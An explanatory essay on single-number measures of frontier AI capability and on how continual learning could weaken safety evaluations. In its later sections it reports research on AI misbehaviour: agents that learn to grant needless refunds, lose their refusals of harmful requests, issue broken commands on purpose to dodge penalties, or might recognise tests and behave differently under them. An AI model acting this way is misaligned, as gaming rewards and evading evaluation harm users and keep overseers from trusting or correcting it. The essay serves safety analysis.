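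OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one. This is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each further drop in loss requires a larger multiple of computing power, so the curve would normally flatten.

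LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the steep stretch of the line may show OpenAI catching up. OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up pre-training for two years, and Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's explanation, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used computing power it already had. If so, extending the line into 2027 would be a mistake. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

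Toby Ord suspected that the bend came partly from the measurement, since OpenAI tests on code and recent models are trained more heavily on code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. These disputes matter more for forecasting when a model will reach 0.70 than for a rule that takes effect at that level, because the rule would apply whenever and however a model got there.

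The flat stretch before the bend is a bigger problem for the proposal. Mowshowitz observes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4, released in early 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in late 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153. Anyone watching only the loss would have seen almost no change over that period, even though models learned to reason at length and to work as agents.

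### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan answered for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

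Loss doesn't capture what a model gains after pre-training. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's example is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The gap is nearly the same on Epoch's index, where they score 129 and 143. Before reasoning models, the leading models had been gaining about six points a year on Epoch's index. At that rate, o1 was more than two years of progress ahead of GPT-4o.

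Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) gives some evidence of how much a cap on loss would slow progress. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the base model behind each one. He then fitted a line to predict a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, while the best open models as a whole gained 13.3 points a year. The gain at fixed loss was therefore 52% of the overall gain, with a margin of 35% to 75%. If this carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

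Ivanov says "at most" because companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover. Even if they did not shift their effort, two years under a cap would add about 14 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o1. He adds that halving the speed may still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount of slowdown. He also tested the same models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and the choice of text made little difference. That weakens Ord's worry about code, at least for open models.

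The measure is easy to game because a single weakness can dominate it. Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise. In the four-token example above, lowering the probability of the last token from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises perplexity from 3.2 to about 18, although the model predicts the other three tokens as well as before. A company near its limit could train such a weakness into its model, and only someone with access to the model would be likely to find it.

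Comparisons between companies fail even when nobody cheats. Each company tests on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Models also split text into tokens differently. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 100 on a file, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and the one that splits it into 80 longer tokens has a loss of 1.25. Anyone can correct for this, as Ivanov did, but Mowshowitz isn't sure that OpenAI corrected for the change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He thinks the numbers needn't be comparable between companies at first, because the most useful information is how the number changes within one family of models.

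Kaplan's last objection is about incentives. A company that can't lower its loss any further can still scale up reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". The July intrusion gives some reason to agree, since OpenAI found that training had reinforced elaborate cheating in the models involved. Kaplan would rather have independent evaluators work inside the companies.

The best argument for tracking loss is that the usual alternative, training compute, is worse. Governments have mostly tied rules to compute, but much of AI's recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently, and loss reflects that progress while a compute limit misses it. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around. Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of capability but had not named one.

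### How abilities combine

Under a scalar risk model, any two systems with the same score are equally dangerous. That can be true even if danger depends on a dozen abilities, as long as they rise together. Suppose every model with a loss of 0.76 had the same skill as an agent and the same ability to learn. Then researchers could assess how dangerous one such model is and apply the result to the next, without knowing how the abilities combine.

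Tracking AI by a single number makes a difference when the capabilities it combines are at different levels. In a hypothetical example, a system scores 0.95 for agentic skill and 0.45 for learning, and some harm becomes possible at a combined score of 0.70.

| How the abilities combine | Calculation | Result | Reaches the threshold of 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.95 + 0.45) / 2 | 0.70 | Yes |
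| Weakest link | the lower of 0.95 and 0.45 | 0.45 | No |
| Weakest link, with notes that lift effective learning to 0.70 | the lower of 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |

If the single number is an average, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, so a system with perfect agentic skill could reach the threshold with a learning score of only 0.40. If the number is instead the lowest score, a learning score below the threshold keeps the system below it, however strong its agentic skill. An intermediate method is to multiply the two scores and take the square root, which gives the system 0.65, just short of the threshold.

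The notes in the last row change the result without changing the model's weights. The model's loss therefore stays the same, and a limit on loss can't account for the difference. This happened in OpenAI's experiment with ARC-AGI-3, where two harness settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6's score on the public games.

Abilities combine differently for each harm. Finding a flaw in downloadable software depends heavily on one or two abilities in which models are strong, so even the average across abilities may understate the danger. Winning over a suspicious maintainer for a year seems to depend more on the model's weakest ability. An industry-wide limit has to use the same method of combining abilities for both.

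### What the capability indices missed

Unlike loss, the Epoch Capabilities Index covers the finished model. Its method resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch assumes that each model has one general capability *C*, that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and that

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

It then finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. For example, if a benchmark had a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 would score 50% and a model at 160 would score 73%. A model that does much better on one benchmark than its *C* predicts still gets only one number, and the fit treats the difference as noise. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may rate low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

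The index has tracked overall progress well. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before, and that both trends are close to straight lines. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, when the earlier trend pointed to about 168.

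The index predicts scores on Earthborne Rangers, Epoch's test of improving with practice, less well. Epoch plots each model's score against the one its index predicts, but doesn't give a figure for how close the fit is. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had lower index scores than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and did worse at the game, as the index would predict. But GPT-5.5 is about five points above GPT-5.2 on the index, and Epoch thought in July that the two were plausibly about equally good at the game. GPT-6 Astra, only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better than Sol, reaching a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one card.

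The index is an even poorer guide to learning itself. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's models rose about nine points on the index, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but Epoch saw no sign that learning from practice had improved. By October, models were gaining two to five objectives from practice. No one could have predicted from the index's steady rise when those gains would start.

Another index showed almost none of Astra's improvement. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Astra at 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC-AGI-3's official score rose from 7.78% for Sol to 99.9% for Astra, or to 62.7% in the simpler harness. This suggests that ARC-AGI-3 carried little or no weight in the index. If it had been one of ten equally weighted tests, even the smaller jump would have added more than five points to the total. For the total to rise by only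 0.3, the other nine scores would have had to fall by an average of almost six points.

This went beyond puzzle games. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, where GPT-5.6 got 78.5%. On the harder ExploitGym, it scored 42.4%, up from 30.3%. Those abilities matter more for break-ins than most of what general indices measure. The 100% somewhat overstates Astra's ability, though, because noze reports that it scored only 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

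Splitting an index into parts helps a little. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, 2026) does this with Epoch's index. Astra leads overall with 166 and scores 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A gap of a few points is roughly a few months of progress. The leader therefore depends on the kind of harm someone has in mind, though neither the mathematics score nor the software engineering score measures lasting learning.

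Progress may also have been slower where experience is scarce. In April 2026, Epoch AI checked four measures of AI capabilities for acceleration and found it in all but one, an index built from WeirdML, where progress followed a single straight line. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. WeirdML is therefore a better guide than the other measures to harms that allow only a few attempts, although it is just one test.

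### Time horizons and forecasts

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known single number for agents. METR times people on software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, uses Claude Opus 4.5 as its example, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model had even odds on a task that takes a person that long, not that it worked for almost five hours.

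METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites that figure. *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses METR's early 2026 update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

An agent on a long task has to find its way around unfamiliar code and recover from wrong guesses, so a longer horizon is partly evidence of learning within the task. But each attempt starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the horizon doesn't measure whether a model does the tenth task better because it did the first nine, which is the kind of improvement Patel wanted from his editors. A model with a one-month horizon may therefore be less useful than its horizon suggests in a job where a person would spend that month getting better.

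The forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, estimates when the time horizon will be long enough for AI to take over a company's coding. It then uses a separate quantity, research taste, for skill at choosing experiments, so it isn't strictly a single-number model. Research taste is close to what Kirgis's agents lacked when they dropped their best ideas too early. The model has no separate term for learning on the job, but a forecaster who thinks an AI programmer must get to know a codebase over many months can account for that by requiring a longer time horizon.

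Suppose one forecaster requires a horizon of a working month, about 167 hours, and another requires a working year, about 2,000 hours, because of the learning gap. The second requirement is 12 times as long, or about 3.6 more doublings, which adds just over a year at 3.5 months per doubling and about two years at seven months. A model built this way can treat the missing ability only as a delay. It can't represent a gap that blocks progress until someone finds a new method, because every requirement is a finite number of doublings away.

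Some rules depend on how fast AI capabilities improve instead of how advanced they are. Anthropic's July 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold that is met if capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company has already met it.

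nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, questions the attribution. The blogger argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar one of its own in late 2025. Epoch's scores roughly fit this. Anthropic's best model gained about 12 points a year between February 2024 and August 2025, and about 21 a year from then until June 2026. nostalgebraist suspects that the later jump was the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving late, and not AI speeding up its own development. METR's investigators had inside evidence that AI was responsible for much of the speed-up, which a public index can't provide. But a rule that relied on the index alone could mistake one cause for the other.

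### When one number is enough

A single number works best for comparing successive models from one company that are built and used in much the same way, when the harm draws on abilities the number tracks. The company can then use loss to recognize that its next model will be a bigger step than the last and needs more testing before anyone uses it. An unusually large drop in loss is a good reason to examine the model closely, even if nobody can predict what they will find.

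Tracking a single number triggers warnings too early when the harm depends on an ability that lags behind general ability. In July 2026 GPT-5.5 had an index score of 159, close to the record of 162, but it learned almost nothing from 30 playthroughs of a board game. A limit based on general ability would have triggered a warning about year-long deception campaigns well before models were good at adapting to a particular victim. Early warnings do less harm than late ones, but companies that stop for a danger that doesn't arrive will be harder to stop the next time.

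Tracking AI by a single number gives warning too late when a harm needs only one strong ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that hadn't yet reached users. Its predecessor, GLM 5.2, scored 152 on Epoch's index in June, about ten points below the leading model, so a limit set near the frontier would probably not have applied to GLM 5.3.

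A single number for ability also leaves out how likely a model is to use that ability. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test, modeled on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulated scenarios, however, Astra attacked outsiders in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 in 7%. Since two tests of the same tendency gave opposite rankings, a measure of text prediction is unlikely to show which model is safer.

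Warnings would come latest for abilities added after the measurement. OpenAI measures loss on the base model, before anyone does reinforcement learning, builds a harness, or puts the model to work. A model that could learn on the job might keep gaining abilities for months after its loss was measured.

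## How lasting learning could be added, and what it would do to the risk

Developers could give models lasting learning in several ways, some of which would let people easily see what a model had learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, compares them using three distinctions. Updates are bounded if they can move an agent only so far from the version its developer tested, and unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far. They are legible if people can read what the agent learned, as they can in a text file, and inscrutable if they can't, as with most changes to weights. Memory is individual if one copy of the model keeps it, and shared if many copies draw on it.

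All three are matters of degree. According to the sequence, the risks are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable, and unreadable memories shared by many copies are a further concern.

| Route | How far the agent can drift | Can people read what it learned? | Who gets the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory files | The weights stay fixed, which limits drift | Yes, if the notes are in plain language | One user, a team or many copies |
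| Periodic retraining on work done | Far, over many rounds, but the developer can test each round | No | Everyone who uses the new version |
| Changes to weights during use | Far, with no obvious point at which to test | No | One copy, or all of them if the developer merges the changes |

### Three routes to lasting learning

Developers already use notes widely. In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball described how Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his old projects when given a new one, and plan around a data problem he had run into two months earlier. He concluded that the gap was easier to close than he had thought. The same month, Mowshowitz predicted that skill files and context would mostly solve continual learning, and that this would be clear within the year. Epoch's October results partly support him. Notes had begun to help models play Earthborne Rangers, but the gains leveled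 off.

Note-taking is hard because Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). Anthropic uses a process it calls "dreaming" to reorganize the notes and correct mistakes in them. According to the LessWrong sequence, there is still a strong case that some learning requires changes to the weights, because models handle many interrelated details badly when they are all in the context window.

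The programming tool Cursor keeps retraining its model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

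Some researchers change the weights while the agent is still working. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the model on the text of its own attempt as it goes. The aim is to stop agents from deteriorating over long tasks, when they repeat failed actions and lose strategies that worked earlier. The training helps while the text contains something new, but an agent that gets stuck trains on its own repetition and drifts further. The system therefore gives less weight to phrases that appeared in earlier updates. Success rates rose by up to 5.0 points in a simulated household and 4.9 points on a set of software bugs, at no more than 1.9 times the usual running cost.

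The gains came mostly on tasks the models could already do, so Wang and colleagues think their method preserves existing abilities more than it adds new ones. Preserving abilities could still help a system act for days without losing track of its task, which dangerous autonomy may require.

*CLaaS* (2026) proposes updating a model's weights from the stream of work its agents do for customers, using each attempt only once. The updates happen behind an ordinary chat interface, so a customer might not notice that the model had changed.

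### Google's sleep framework, step by step

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, liken today's models to people with amnesia, as Transformer does. Their system treats a model as a chain of memory blocks. The blocks at the fast end change often and hold recent experience, while those at the slow end rarely change. A cycle has five steps:

1. While awake, the model takes in new text, and its fast blocks absorb it. Before an update overwrites what a fast block holds, the model stops taking input and goes to sleep.
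2. The system calculates the fast block's update but does not apply it yet.
3. It adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block. It trains only these, until a model with the pending update and the new weights responds the way the old model did.
4. It applies the update, clears the temporary weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block, and switches on the new weights in the slower one.
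5. The model then "dreams" by writing practice material about what it has just learned, with some unrelated knowledge mixed in. The system trains a separate copy on each promising dream and rewards the model for dreams that improved the copy.

The old weights stay frozen during step 3, which protects what the model already knew. But this means the model uses more weights after every sleep. This dreaming differs from Anthropic's, which tidies text that people can read.

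In one experiment, the model studied 200 passages and then answered 974 questions about them without seeing the text. It scored 31.9% before studying, 32.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 46.2% after the full sleep cycle. The cycle without dreaming scored 36.2%, so dreaming supplied most of the gain. In a second experiment, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, one after the other. A model relying on in-context learning lost most of its gains, while one with three stages of sleep did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

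Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the work to a wider audience in October 2026. The experiments used small models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, while Patel estimates that the leading models have trillions. Fewer than half the answers were right even after sleep, so the framework is far from providing the video editor Patel wanted. Sleep does give developers a natural point to test the model before it wakes, though they may choose not to.

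### Sutton and Javed's case for never stopping

Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, thinks a separate term for continual learning makes no sense because all learning is continual. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they explain their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it must keep updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", so they disagree with Google's dreaming approach. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from continual backprop, a training method the two have worked on. They aim to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20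 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

Their company depends on this view being right and has yet to show such a system. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion from existing products. Recommendation systems already receive data on whether people click, and coding assistants on whether programmers accept a suggestion, so both could keep learning from it.

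If Sutton and Javed are right, notes and occasional retraining will always lag behind the world. The most capable agents would then be those whose weights keep changing, and they would also be the hardest to inspect.

### Why test results would expire

A model doesn't need lasting learning to break into a computer, but tests of whether it can do so depend on the model staying the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes today's sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A government institute tests a fixed model, and the report remains valid until the next version.

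The article then describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes every test and goes on learning from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and after six months it knows much more about exploiting them. Other users push back when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to be honest, so it learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognize safety tests by their formal style and behave more cautiously during them. All of this could happen without anyone attacking it. Its refusals also depend on the same weights that its learning changes, so it could forget its safety training as it could anything else.

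The pace of retraining makes this worse. If a developer released a new version every five hours, the results of a week-long evaluation would be 33 versions out of date.

The LessWrong sequence calls this the loss of the "last-mover advantage". Developers now have the final say over what a model has learned before release. Some of them filter dangerous material out of the training data, but an agent that learns could pick up the same material in use. A malicious user could supply it one example at a time, which would be harder to filter than the complete dataset a customer uploads to a fine-tuning service today. Testers would also struggle to reproduce months of memories in which one event led to another.

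Part of this protection has already gone, because many agents can search the web and Epoch's October results showed that a short test can miss what a model gains with practice. But frozen weights still limit how wrong an old test result can become. The gap in continual learning therefore helps keep test results reliable, including those for harms that the gap does nothing to prevent.

### An agent that learns to give refunds

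Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent that keeps notes on which conversations ended well. Customers with broken goods got refunds and gave high ratings, so the agent correctly notes that refunds and high ratings go together. Later, a customer only wants to know when a parcel will arrive, and the agent offers a refund. The customer is delighted, so the agent records another success and becomes a little more likely to do the same next time.

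The weakest feedback an agent can learn from in *Learning on the Job* is a single bit, which in the real world could be a customer confirming that a problem is solved. An agent would get that confirmation as easily by issuing a needless refund as by giving a good answer.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had scored well before, even though it now hurt the user or the business. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing. Shao and colleagues wrote these histories by hand, so the 60% measures how models respond to a misleading record,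 not how often real use creates one. But they saw similar results when they simulated whole conversations.

Their other memory experiment is more worrying because nothing in the agent's record rewarded bad behavior. A coding agent worked through ordinary software tasks for three rounds and wrote notes on the strategies that helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the notes, and no change to its weights, it refused 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A person checking the notes for danger might well have found only advice about fixing bugs, so being able to read an agent's updates is less of a safeguard than it sounds.

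Changing the weights also made models less safe. This happened to every model that Shao and colleagues tested after it had trained on tasks it generated itself. After its training, one agent that operated a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites.

Newer models have the same weakness. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 as personal assistants to a fictional person, with 89 files including email, health records and finances. The agents did a series of ordinary tasks and could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or skills after feedback. Das and colleagues then switched off the learning and gave the agents new tasks that they could complete safely. With one exception, the agents that had learned finished more of these tasks than identical agents that hadn't, but they also broke safety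 rules that the others kept. One agent, for example, had learned to be thorough and later gave someone access details that the person didn't need.

Das and colleagues revised each test up to five times to find such a failure, and chose tests that the non-learning agents passed. Their results therefore show that learning can cause these failures but give little indication of how often it would. They also found that reading the agents' reasoning caught much of the unsafe behavior with few false alarms.

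Drift has happened in a commercial product too. Cursor threw out training examples in which Composer had issued a broken command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that edits were falling and changed the rewards.

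Jackson and colleagues argue that models find it harder to get away with such tricks in real use than in a simulation, because real users complain. But users have reason to complain only when a trick hurts them, not when it gets them an unnecessary refund or the help they wanted with a crime.

### From bad habits to new aims

These experiments show agents picking up shortcuts and losing caution, but not acquiring long-term goals of their own, which would matter more for dangerous autonomy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes two ways agents could acquire such goals.

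The first is value systematization, AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to see one's old values as special cases of something simpler. A person might start with ordinary moral intuitions and conclude that they all come down to maximizing welfare. An agent with conflicting instructions might reason its way to a similar simplification. Today that reasoning is usually lost when the session ends, but an agent with lasting memory could keep the conclusion and act on it for months.

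Aims could also spread between copies of a model that share a memory. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that a desire for influence would spread especially well, because it gives a copy a reason to shape what later copies want. A simpler kind of spread occurred in the July intrusion, when one agent acted on another's false permission. If the memory is plain text, an agent could also copy everything it had learned by copying a few files, without stealing the model's weights.

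### Keeping a learning model within limits

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a learning model to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, and retesting it if it moves too far. It also suggests logs of what the model learned, continuous monitoring by regulators, and separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behavior from the parts that learn. Nobody has fully developed any of these measures.

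A rule that limits drift has to compare each version of a model with the one that passed the tests, not with the one before it. Suppose a rule let the refusal rate for harmful requests fall by no more than half a percentage point per update. Each update would look harmless, but 90 of them could produce the whole 45-point drop that Shao and colleagues saw. At one update every five hours, that would take less than three weeks.

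Lasting learning could also improve safety. Readable memories would give monitors more to check, and an agent that remembered its past might report its own behavior more accurately. Developers could correct a fault soon after it appeared instead of waiting for the next version. The sequence suggests a little training in good character each day before the model resumes work.

### Nesov's case that shallow learning adds little danger

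Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, argues that early continual learning might alert the world to AGI without yet bringing its dangers. In his account, pre-training gives models broad but shallow intelligence, while reinforcement learning gives them deep, creative skill in narrow areas that developers pick by hand. If continual learning only helps a model adapt to a particular job at the shallow level, companies could replace many more workers, which the public and politicians would notice. But the systems would be no better at the creative work that could threaten humanity. Nesov limits the claim to 2026 through 2028, before the next big increase in computing power, and excludes AI that can apply reinforcement learning to itself to gain new skills.

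One person replied that lasting learning should greatly lengthen the tasks an AI can handle, which seems dangerous in itself. Nesov answered that this alone wouldn't bring AGI sooner. Another person agreed about the next five years but expected faster progress in the 2030s, when continual learning would bring the dangers of AGI. Someone else doubted that anyone would notice if AI gained lasting learning. He knew a professor who in February 2024 gave students extra credit for telling ChatGPT that he was the leading expert in his field, because the professor believed ChatGPT would remember this in conversations with other people.

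Wang and colleagues' results fit Nesov's picture because their method preserved existing skills but added no new ones. Cursor's retraining is closer to his exception because it applies reinforcement learning to live work, although people chose the rewards and the only skill was programming. Whether his argument holds depends largely on whether rewards from ordinary jobs can build deep skills in many fields without people choosing each reward.

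Nesov was also writing about human extinction and disempowerment, a much higher bar than dangerous autonomy. Even if he is right about that, shallow learning could still undo safety measures. A coding agent's own notes on ordinary software tasks cut its refusals of harmful requests by almost half.

### What safety researchers expect

The LessWrong sequence includes a survey of AI safety researchers. Ten replied, though not all of them answered every question, and one asked for their answers to be left out of the results. Five gave their names, including Mallen and Nikola Jurkovic of METR. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do the tasks that account for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.

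| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will agents that learn continually be widespread within three years? | 5 of 7 put it below 50%, and 3 of those below 30% |
| Will the first transformative AIs be continual learners? | 4 of 6 put it above 50%, and 3 of those above 70% |
| Will such agents reflect on their goals? | 8 of 9 expect so |
| Will reflection cause significant goal drift in early transformative ones? | 3 of 7 expect so |

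The respondents disagreed widely. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. All respondents were on the same side of the midpoint on only three of 18 numerical questions. All of them expected continual learning to give attackers more ways to retrain a model for harmful purposes, and all thought research to clarify the subject would be valuable. The survey was low-effort by the sequence's own description, and its nine respondents are too few to represent a field.

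Definitions also affected the answers. Two comments objected that the survey's definition seemed to require changes to the weights, and anyone who read it that way would give a later date than someone who counted notes as learning. One respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread use within three years, but would have given 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another expected a wait of 10 to 15 years.

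Most of those who answered seem to think the gap will last several years but close by the time AI can do most jobs. If so, governments and companies have those years to replace tests that assume a fixed model. They may have less time than the forecasts suggest. One respondent thought AI companies might already be much closer to closing the gap, because their internal agents may share a great deal through common code and skill files, which outsiders can't see.
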